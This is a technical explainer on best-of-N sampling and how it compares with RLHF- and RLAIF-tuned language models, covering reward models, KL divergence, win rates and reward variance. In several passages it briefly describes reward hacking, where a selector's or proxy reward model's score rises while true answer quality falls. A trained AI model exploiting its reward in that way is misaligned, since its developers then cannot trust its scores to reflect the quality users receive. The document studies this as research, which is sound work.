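# Best-of-N sampling as a test and alignment method for language models, and its comparison with RLAIF-tuned models

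## What are best-of-N sampling and RLAIF-tuned models?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program samples N answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. In best-of-5, the running example from here on, the user sees only one of the five answers.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) puts similar scores to a different use. Developers have a language model judge answers, and then train a model until its own answers earn good judgements. The training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a single attempt should now be a better one. The result is an RLAIF-tuned model. Testing best-of-N "against" RLAIF-tuned models means comparing the two: can a model without that training, given several attempts and something to pick among them, match a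 model that has had it? (Researchers also write of optimising "against" a reward model. There the word has another sense, that of pushing the reward model's score up.)

### One prompt, five answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The same prompt can give different answers because one different token early on can change the rest of the text.

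A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the software samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. Best-of-N needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 the software always picks the most likely token and five samples would be five copies of the same answer.

Suppose someone asks why leaves turn red in autumn, and the generator (the model that writes the candidates) produces the five answers below. The scores are invented.

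| Candidate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tree is dying. | −0.8 |
| 2 | The green pigment fades and other colours show. | 0.7 |
| 3 | Chlorophyll breaks down, and many trees make new red pigments at the same time. | 1.9 |
| 4 | Frost burns them. | −1.4 |
| 5 | Chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers red pigment that was in the leaf all summer. | 1.2 |

The selector, which is whatever picks the winner, returns candidate 3. In symbols, with x for the prompt, y₁ to y₅ for the answers and r for the score:

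y* = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, 5

The selector may be a model trained to score answers, a general language model prompted to grade them, or an automatic check such as running a program's tests. It can only pick from what the generator wrote. If none of the five had mentioned new pigment, best-of-5 would have returned a worse explanation. The selector can also pick a bad answer when a better one is available. Candidate 5 reads well but is mostly wrong, since the yellow pigments are in the leaf all summer but the red ones mostly are not, and a selector that scored it 2.0 would have sent it to the user. Errors like this, where the score rises but the quality does not, are called reward hacking.

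### Where the scores come from

In most of the research, the selector is a reward model, which learns from comparisons how to score answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. So developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they choose.

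The work that set the pattern for language models came from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 such choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number. To turn choices into numbers they relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

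P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. In the example above, candidate 3 scores 1.2 points higher than candidate 2, so the formula gives a 77% chance that a person would prefer candidate 3. Its lead of 2.7 points over candidate 1 gives a 94% chance. Chess ratings use the same idea, and *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes the formula as borrowed from matching players in games.

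Training runs the formula the other way round, because the choices are known and the scores are not. For every pair the reward model incurs a loss of

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. A lead of 1.2 for the answer that people preferred costs 0.26. The same lead for the answer they rejected costs 1.46.

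The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the result, and a score of 1.9 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

On news articles, which were absent from its training comparisons, the larger of the two main reward models agreed with the hired labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). Much of the noise is therefore in the human judgements themselves, and no reward model trained on them will remove it.

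### From reranking to best-of-N

Before chatbots, speech recognisers and translation systems already produced several candidate outputs and reordered them with a second model to pick one, a step called reranking. Stiennon and colleagues trace their version of reward modelling to a related field, "learning to rank", whose methods are used to order search results.

They used best-of-N to test whether ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, was worth optimising. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from one fixed model, picked the best by ROUGE or by a reward model, and asked people to judge the winners. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with a reward model. They called best-of-N an inefficient way to optimise, but chose it because it is simple and uses only the order of the scores, so metrics with different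 scales can be compared fairly.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest, as an alternative to reinforcement learning on the same reward model. Their best system used best-of-64 and no reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N is still used both to produce answers and to compare models. Producing answers this way takes extra computation on each query, and Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. Researchers can compare reward models by having each select from the same generator's answers, or compare generators by applying the same reward model to each one's answers. Best-of-N also serves as a baseline for training methods such as reinforcement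 learning, to check whether choosing the best of a few answers from the original model would have worked as well.

Terminology for best-of-N sampling varies. OpenAI treats "best-of-n sampling", "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms in a post on the mathematics of optimising imperfect measures, and the WebGPT team used the first two for one procedure. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a convenient distribution and keeping or discarding each draw by a test, so that the kept draws follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method in which developers generate answers, score them, and fine-tune the model on the best. In his example, with five prompts and four answers to each, taking the five highest scores overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. Best-of-N sampling can't skip a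 prompt this way, because it has to return an answer to every user.

### Training on the score: RLHF

RLAIF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, on example answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions. Second, they collect comparisons and train a reward model, as above. Third, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. An early example of RLHF, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used 5,000 human comparisons for the task of continuing a text in a given style. In each comparison, a person picked the best of four continuations.

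Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the weights gradually and limits how far each update can shift the model's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the starting model.

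That starting point, the reference model, matters in the third step as well. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it learned from, so developers charge the language model for moving away. The quantity that Stiennon and colleagues maximised was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model would write an answer 5% of the time and the tuned model 20% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is 1.39.

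Averaging that logarithm over answers sampled from the tuned model gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution of outputs has moved from another. It is measured here in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. For example, OpenAI's post considers a rule that keeps sampling from the original model until an answer falls in a chosen set. If one in ten of the original model's answers falls in that set, the rule moves the outputs by 2.3 nats. Best-of-N also has a KL divergence from the original model, because returning only the highest-scoring answer changes what users see even though the weights don't change.

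### RLAIF

RLAIF keeps this process but replaces the people who compare answers with an AI model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, and they used a short "constitution" of principles in plain English instead of human labels for harm.

The procedure had two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers had it criticise and rewrite its answer four times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model received the pair as a multiple-choice question, along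 with one of 16 principles, and the probabilities it gave to options A and B became the label. The researchers trained one reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to produce the first RLAIF model.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took the people out of the labelling altogether and compared the result with ordinary RLHF. Their pipeline is now the standard description of the method:

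1. A large language model, PaLM 2 L from Google, reads a prompt with two answers and gives a probability to each being the better one. It does so twice with the order swapped, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, and the two results are averaged.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, which may be as lukewarm as 60 to 40.
3. A much smaller model, already fine-tuned on examples, trains on the reward model's scores by reinforcement learning.

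The study reported its results as win rates. A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which evaluators prefer one system's answer to another's. If ties are allowed, each counts as half a win for both sides, so 50% means that neither system is better. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to its fine-tuned starting point 71% of the time, and the RLHF model to the same starting point 73% of the time. When the RLAIF and RLHF models were compared directly, each had a win rate of 50%. A win rate depends on the opponent, so 71% against a weak system may be a smaller achievement than 55% against a strong one.

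Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. In the standard pipeline, the reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote before tuning, so it becomes less reliable as tuning changes what the model writes. In direct RLAIF, a language model instead grades each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average grade weighted by the probability of each number, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives 7.4 before rescaling. On summarisation, evaluators preferred the direct variant to the standard pipeline 60% of the time when both used a small grader. On helpful dialogue, the grader was the same model that training started from, and the tuned model still won 66% of comparisons with it. The same grading prompt could have been used to select answers for best-of-5 without any training.

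AI feedback has since become common. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject, Lambert attributes the spread of AI-generated training data to its price and speed, and to the arrival of GPT-4-class models that could produce it well enough.

The word "untuned" is still ambiguous. A generator without preference training may be purely pretrained, or it may already have learned from example answers, in which case it starts far ahead. All the starting models in Lee and colleagues' study had learned from examples, as had the generator behind WebGPT's best-of-64, which was first trained to imitate people using the browser. Nakano and colleagues had little choice, because a purely pretrained model would not have known the browser's commands, and sampling 64 attempts would not have taught it them.

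## What does choosing the best of five samples do to a model's outputs?

Best-of-5 sampling changes only how often each of the generator's possible answers reaches the user. Probability theory gives the exact size of this change, which is the same for every prompt, generator and selector as long as the generator samples its answers independently and no two tie on the score.

### How the odds shift

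If we sampled a huge number of answers to one prompt from the reference model (here, the unchanged generator) and ranked them from lowest score to highest, an answer's quantile, u, would be its position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An answer at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's answers to that prompt. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls at or below u is u itself.

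The best of five falls at or below u only if all five answers do. That has probability u⁵, or uᴺ for N samples. Differentiating uᴺ gives the density of the winner's position:

N · u^(N−1)

A single sample's quantile has a density of 1 everywhere, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by Nuᴺ⁻¹. For best-of-5, the multiplier is 5u⁴.

| Quantile of the answer | Multiplier under best-of-5 |
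|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 |

If a model's answers are ranked from worst to best, choosing the best of five samples makes those in the lower two thirds rarer and the rest more common. The chosen answer comes from the top fifth 67% of the time and from the bottom half 3% of the time.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives the same multiplier and calculates how much variety remains after the reweighting. A large pool of answers weighted this way carries as much statistical information as an unweighted pool (2N−1)/N² times its size. For N = 5 that is 36%, so 1,000 weighted answers carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

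Best-of-5 is at least as likely as a single sample to reach any given minimum on the selector's score. If a single sample falls short with probability u, all five fall short with probability u⁵, which is never larger than u. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, concludes from this that the average score and the average of the worst outcomes both go up.

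### Win rate, distance and gain

Suppose we draw a sixth answer from the reference model and compare its score with the highest score among the first five. All six answers come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The sixth answer beats the best of the first five only if it scores highest of all six, which happens one time in six. Best-of-5 therefore has a win rate of 5/6, or 83.3%, and best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1).

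An answer's quantile is its chance of beating a random answer from the same model. The winner's average quantile is therefore equal to its win rate, 5/6.

This calculation uses the selector's own scores to decide which answer wins. A selector that assigned scores at random would also achieve an 83.3% win rate by those scores, but the answers would be no better than before. A win rate is therefore evidence of quality only when a separate judge compares the answers. It is still a natural measure for this kind of analysis, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer it to average true reward because developers already train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons.

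The KL divergence takes one more step. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of the multiplier:

KL = average of log(N · u^(N−1)) = log N + (N−1) × (average of log u)

For the winner of N samples, the average of log u is −1/N (integrate log u against the density above). So

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

and for N = 5 this is 1.61 − 0.80 = 0.81 nats. OpenAI offers a rough check on the formula. Best-of-N is something like taking the top 1/N of the distribution, and always answering from the top fifth would move the outputs by log 5, or 1.61 nats. Best-of-5 moves them half as far because a third of its winners come from lower down.

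The increase in score depends on how the scores are spread. If they follow a normal curve, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the model's mean. In the example of the red leaves, the five scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If that were typical of the model's answers to the question, best-of-5 would add about 1.6 points on average.

| N | Mean quantile and win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Mean gain in score (standard deviations) |
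|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Each row adds about 0.6 standard deviations to the one before, but the number of extra samples needed rises from 1 to 3, 11 and then 48. The win rate flattens even faster because it can't pass 100%, and going from 16 samples to 64 adds only about four percentage points. The KL divergence keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of N. OpenAI regards this slow growth as the method's main limitation, since a divergence of 10 nats would need about 60,000 samples per prompt.

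Best-of-5 changes the model's output distribution fairly little for the win rate it achieves. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a rule that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a fixed score. If a share w of the model's answers reach that score, the rule has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/w). To match best-of-5's win rate of 83.3%, the rule would have to accept the top third of answers, which gives a KL divergence of 1.10 nats, compared with 0.81 for best-of-5. It would need only three samples on average, though, so it would take less computation. The rule is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing, for each prompt, what score marks the top third.

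The size of the shift, measured by KL divergence, also limits how much the mean score can rise. For normally distributed scores, a bound in Mroueh's paper implies that no method can raise the mean by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At 0.81 nats, the limit is 1.27 standard deviations, and best-of-5 achieves 1.16.

### What ties do to the formulas

These formulas assume that no two answers score the same. OpenAI stated this condition in 2022 when it gave log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence. But ties can easily occur with language models, because a model may write the same short answer several times and some selectors give only a few different scores. Many papers treated the formula as exact anyway. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller.

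They start from the exact distribution. Let F be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than answer y, and F₋ the share that score strictly lower. If different answers have different scores, best-of-N returns y with probability

Fᴺ − F₋ᴺ

The first term is the chance that all N samples score no higher than y, and the second removes the cases where they all score lower. One of the paper's examples has three possible answers, which the model gives 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, from worst to best. With N = 5, the formula gives 0.2%, 58.8% and 41.0%. The worst answer almost disappears, the best becomes about four times as common, and the middle one hardly changes.

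Another example from the same paper shows how far off the KL formula can be. Take a pass/fail score, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a generator that passes half the time. Best-of-5 fails only if all five attempts fail, which happens once in 32 times, so it passes 96.9% of the time. The KL divergence is

0.969 × log(0.969/0.5) + 0.031 × log(0.031/0.5) ≈ 0.55 nats

where the formula for untied scores gives 0.81. The win rate is lower too. Best-of-5 beats a single attempt outright when it passes and the single attempt fails, which happens 48.4% of the time. The two tie in 50% of comparisons, and half of that counts as wins, for a total of 73.4%.

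More samples can't raise these figures much. Even with unlimited samples, the win rate reaches only 75%, because half of the single attempts also pass, and the KL divergence reaches only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula would give 3.17 nats for 64 samples.

The passing programs in this example need not be identical. Choi and colleagues work out the case where different answers share a score and the selector picks among the top ones at random. Each passing program then becomes 1.94 times as likely, whether it is elegant or barely works. The smooth formula gives too high a value because it assumes that selection keeps favouring better answers all the way up, when it actually favours none of the tied answers over the others.

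The correction is negligible for long free-form answers with finely graded scores. Beirami and colleagues show that if different answers have different scores and no single answer has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ, and the win rate falls short of N/(N+1) by at most (N−1)δ/2. With N = 5 and no answer more likely than one in 10,000, these errors are at most 0.004 nats and 0.0002. The formula is less accurate for short factual questions, because most of the candidates are identical and the selector has almost nothing to choose between. When the researchers asked an instruction-tuned Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

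Coarse grading can cause ties even when all the answers are different. A language model that grades in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will often give two good answers the same grade. Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF avoids most such ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

Beirami and colleagues propose replacing the formula with an estimate that uses the reference model's probability for the answer that best-of-N returned. In the pass/fail example, the estimate is 0.58 nats, against a true value of 0.55. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but their paper does not prove it. Published charts that plot quality against KL divergence using the old formula overstate how far best-of-N moves the model, and so understate its performance at a given distance.

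### When the score is only partly right

The gains so far are in the selector's score, but users care about quality. If score and quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, an answer one standard deviation above average in score is, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. The highest-scoring of five answers averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in score, so its expected quality is 0.6 × 1.16, or about 0.70, standard deviations above the mean.

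The missing 0.46 is lost because picking the highest score favours answers the selector overrated as well as answers that are good. With a perfect selector, the gain would be 0.56 standard deviations from two samples and 0.85 from three, so five samples with this selector improve quality somewhat less than three with a perfect one. A judge who could see true quality would prefer the winner to a single sample about 70% of the time instead of 83%.

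The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but a plausible one. In this model, it means that the selector orders a random pair of answers correctly about 70% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with human labelers on news summaries at a similar rate, but the comparison is loose because the pairs in that study weren't random draws from one model.

In the normal model, the same 60% of the score gain carries over to quality at every N, which may not be true of real selectors. More samples would then always help, and the quality gain at N = 64 would be 1.41 standard deviations. In practice, a selector can be good at telling bad answers from decent ones but poor at ranking the best. This weakness would not be visible in its overall correlation with quality, but it would show up in best-of-N results, which depend on the top of the ranking.

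Choi and colleagues built a forecast that takes this into account. They approximate the gain in human-rated quality from a small shift of d nats towards high-scoring answers as

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

The coefficient A is √2 times the covariance of score and quality, divided by the standard deviation of the score. It measures whether higher scores go with better answers overall. B corrects for the shape of the relationship. When A is positive, a negative B means that the gains start to level off. The researchers estimated both coefficients from 30% of the human-rated items and predicted the gains on the other 70%. On datasets that included summaries and translations, forecasts using both coefficients had smaller errors than those using A alone.

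However, they tested the forecast only up to 0.10 nats. Best-of-2 already moves the outputs by 0.19 nats and best-of-5 by 0.81, so the results support the idea that correlation isn't enough, but they don't give a number for best-of-5. At larger N, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, as happened with three generators on school mathematics problems in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026).

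All these gains are relative to the same generator's usual output, so an answer at the 83rd percentile may range from excellent on an easy prompt to useless on a hard one. Rho and Lee (2025) argue that reward models trained on pairwise comparisons learn which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable, so best-of-N may return the least bad of several unacceptable answers. They consider hard prompts especially risky because each extra sample is another chance for a bad answer to be accepted.

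### Answers that the generator rarely gives

Selection cannot return an answer that the generator did not sample. If an answer turns up with frequency p on a single attempt, the chance that N attempts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Frequency of the answer | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

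If a model gives a rare answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples contains it is close to N × p. Best-of-5 can therefore make an answer at most five times as likely, even with a perfect selector. This helps a great deal with an answer that the untuned model already gives now and then, but hardly at all with one that it almost never gives. Training has no such limit, and could in principle turn an answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts into its usual one. This is the main reason to doubt that a few extra samples can always replace tuning.

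Increasing N can change a model's outputs abruptly. In one of Beirami and colleagues' constructed cases, the model has five possible answers, and the best one has a probability of one in 10,000. As N rises, best-of-N soon returns the second-best answer almost every time. The KL divergence from the original model then stays nearly flat until N reaches about 10,000 and the best answer starts to appear.

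How much a model gains from five attempts depends on how its successes are spread across problems, as well as on its average success rate. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, five attempts produce at least one correct answer on 41% of problems. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, its average is also 10%, but five attempts don't raise it. Real models fall between these two cases, because they solve some problems easily, some occasionally and some never. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues on several kinds of problem with checkable answers, in which the share solved by at least one sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The model in the first case would reach 41% only if the selector always picked a correct answer when there was one.

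Coverage is the amount of probability that the reference model gives to good answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows theoretically that coverage is important for any method that uses an imperfect reward model and extra computation to try to improve a model's answers.

One way to raise coverage without training is to change the prompt. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, use in-context learning, which means putting worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Their method has three steps:

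1. It retrieves earlier responses that earned high rewards and are relevant to the current query and task.
2. The reference model rewrites these responses in the format and style that the task calls for.
3. The rewritten examples go into the prompt, and the model then samples its N candidates as usual.

The examples make high-reward answers more likely on each attempt, so the reward model has better candidates to pick from. If they raised the frequency of a good answer from 1% to 10%, the chance of finding one in five samples would rise from 4.9% to 41%. Lei and colleagues tested the method with several generators on mathematical reasoning and safety, and found that it performed better than ordinary best-of-N at the same N and needed fewer samples to reach a given level of performance. They also analyse mathematically how the examples shift a pretrained model towards high-reward answers.

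Unlike plain best-of-N, the method needs a stock of good responses to retrieve from. The 83.3% win rate and 0.81 nats for best-of-5 are now relative to a single answer from the same model given the same examples. Those examples move the model away from the original by an amount that depends on the prompt and can't be calculated from N.

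## How does selecting by reward differ from training on reward?

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both make high-scoring answers more common than they are in the reference model's output. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas the result of reinforcement learning also depends on how large they are.

### Scores and ranks

The quantity that RLHF maximises, reward minus β times the KL divergence, has a known best solution. If training reached it exactly, the tuned model would give answer y with probability

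π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a tilted distribution. An answer that scores β points higher than another gains on it by a factor of e, or about 2.72, so a small β (a weak penalty) gives a steep tilt. RLAIF with the same penalty has the same target, with scores that come from an AI model.

Suppose the generator gave only the five answers about red leaves, each 20% of the time. The table shows how often users would see each answer under the two methods, and what happens if the reward model's scores all double.

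| Answer | Score | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1, scores doubled | Best-of-5, with either set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 52.6% | 74.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 26.1% | 18.4% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 4 | −1.4 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Best-of-5 depends only on the order of the scores. If the reward model gave candidate 3 an abnormally high score of 19, the tilted distribution would return it almost every time, but best-of-5 would still return it 67.2% of the time. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a training objective based on ranks may be less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the rewards, which often causes trouble in reinforcement learning.

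Ignoring the size of the scores also has a drawback. On a prompt where all the answers score within a hundredth of a point of one another, best-of-5 still moves the outputs by 0.81 nats, the same amount as on a prompt where some answers are excellent and others terrible. The tilted distribution would barely change the outputs on the first prompt but would change them a great deal on the second.

Best-of-N also produces a tilted distribution, but for a different reward. When N = 5, it multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by 5u⁴, which equals 5 · exp(4 log u). This is the solution to an RLHF problem with reward log u and β = 1/4. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) derives the general rule, β = 1/(N−1), so choosing N sets the strength of the penalty.

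The logarithm makes selection better at avoiding bad answers than at finding the best ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises log u by 0.69, compared with only 0.12 from the 80th to the 90th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this shape and the insensitivity to scale make the reward harder to hack than an ordinary one.

### Why best-of-N is close to the best possible trade-off

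Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. Since a method's win rate is the average quantile of the answers it returns, this is the RLHF problem again, with u itself as the reward. The solution is

π_ref(y | x) · exp(c·u) / constant

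where a larger c allows a larger KL divergence. Best-of-N has log u where this formula has u, and the results are nearly the same. At best-of-5's divergence of 0.81 nats, c is about 6 and the best possible win rate is 83.6%, compared with 83.3% for best-of-5. The gap is widest at N = 2 (67.6% against 66.7%) and shrinks as N grows. The optimal distribution puts slightly more weight at both ends. It makes the very top answer 6.0 times as likely, where best-of-5 makes it 5 times as likely, and it multiplies the probability of an answer at the 25th percentile by 0.07 instead of 0.02.

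The proof assumes that no two answers tie, as do the simple formulas for win rate and KL divergence. It also assumes that the score used for selection is the true reward. With an imperfect reward model, best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate as measured by that model's scores, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about quality.

The result also depends on win rate being the right goal. Win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, and Gui and colleagues accept that it is the wrong measure when rewards have a meaningful absolute scale. If scores follow a normal curve, ideal KL-penalised training at 0.81 nats would raise the average score by 1.27 standard deviations, which is the most possible at that KL divergence and slightly more than best-of-5 achieves. However, its win rate would be 81.6%, lower than that of best-of-5.

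KL divergence is an imperfect proxy for unwanted side effects. In experiments, Gui and colleagues found large changes in answer length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. The theorem also does not account for the compute needed to draw N samples, and it compares ideal distributions, which real training may not reach.

### Small changes and large ones

Best-of-N becomes impractical when a large change is needed. The KL divergence from the base model is close to log N − 1 for large N, so reaching 10 nats takes about e¹¹, or 60,000, samples. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by 2.72.

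OpenAI chose 10 nats for this calculation because reinforcement learning had typically reached about that distance, in tasks such as summarisation, before true quality began to fall. Training reaches that distance more easily than best-of-N because small changes to each token's distribution add up over an answer. An average shift of 0.1 nats per token moves a 100-token answer by 10 nats. The shift also stays in the weights and carries over to new prompts, while best-of-N has to sample and select again for each prompt.

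Increasing N from 64 to 60,000 would raise the win rate, measured by the selector's scores, only from 98.5% to 99.998%. The reason to draw so many samples is to find answers that the reference model almost never gives.

OpenAI observed that best-of-N improves the output more than reinforcement learning does per nat of KL divergence from the original model when the total divergence is small, but needs far more computation when it is large. Selection is therefore better suited than training to small changes, but not to large ones.

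### A good selector can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can be ideal for selection and still work badly in training. The selection claim holds because a reward model that puts every pair of answers in the right order gives its highest score to the best of the N candidates.

The speed of reinforcement learning depends on reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that a particular generator is likely to give. Reinforcement learning samples answers and makes those that score above average more probable. If the scores are nearly equal, each update changes the generator little, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This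 limit scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the limit ten times as long.

The paper also constructs two extreme reward models, in a proof that uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The first reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives almost the same score to everything the language model is likely to write, and training with it can be arbitrarily slow. The second gets nearly every comparison wrong but scores one very good answer far above the rest, and training soon makes that answer common. If the second were used for best-of-5 sampling, it would return the worst of the five answers whenever the very good one was not among them.

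To test the idea on a real language model, they tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model already trained on examples. An existing high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on its judgements and made a sixth proxy by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards they compared, adjusted to a common scale.

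| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the generator's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the generator's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Proxy trained on answers from an existing dataset | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed reward, which had perfect ranking but low variance, raised true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still mattered, because with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. After one pass, an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better (a correlation of 0.94) than variance alone (0.83). The experiment shows that low variance can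 outweigh perfect ranking, but because the squeezed reward is artificial, it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

In programming, too, a reward can be suitable for selection but harmful in training. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model that solved 21.1% of a set of contest problems on its first attempt. Training on the fraction of tests passed raised this to 25.7%, while training on a strict pass/fail score lowered it to 9.2%. The pass/fail score would have been enough for choosing among finished programs, since only programs that pass every test count as solutions. But when every attempt in a training batch fails, the scores are identical and give no direction for improvement. That would explain a lack of progress, though not such a large fall.

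Using the same reward model for best-of-5 and a tuned model doesn't make the comparison fair, because a reward model that ranks responses well but gives them similar scores favours selection. How much the scores vary also depends on the model generating the responses, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for training one language model was not always the best for another.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

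Best-of-N can also serve as a training target. Training a model this way is called distillation, and it aims to make the model's single answer as good as the one selected from N samples.

The obvious way to train a model to imitate best-of-N sampling is to fine-tune it on the best-of-N answers to a set of training prompts. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini and colleagues found a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The model learns slowly because this method doesn't use the losing answers. Three methods from 2024 use the same kind of data more effectively.

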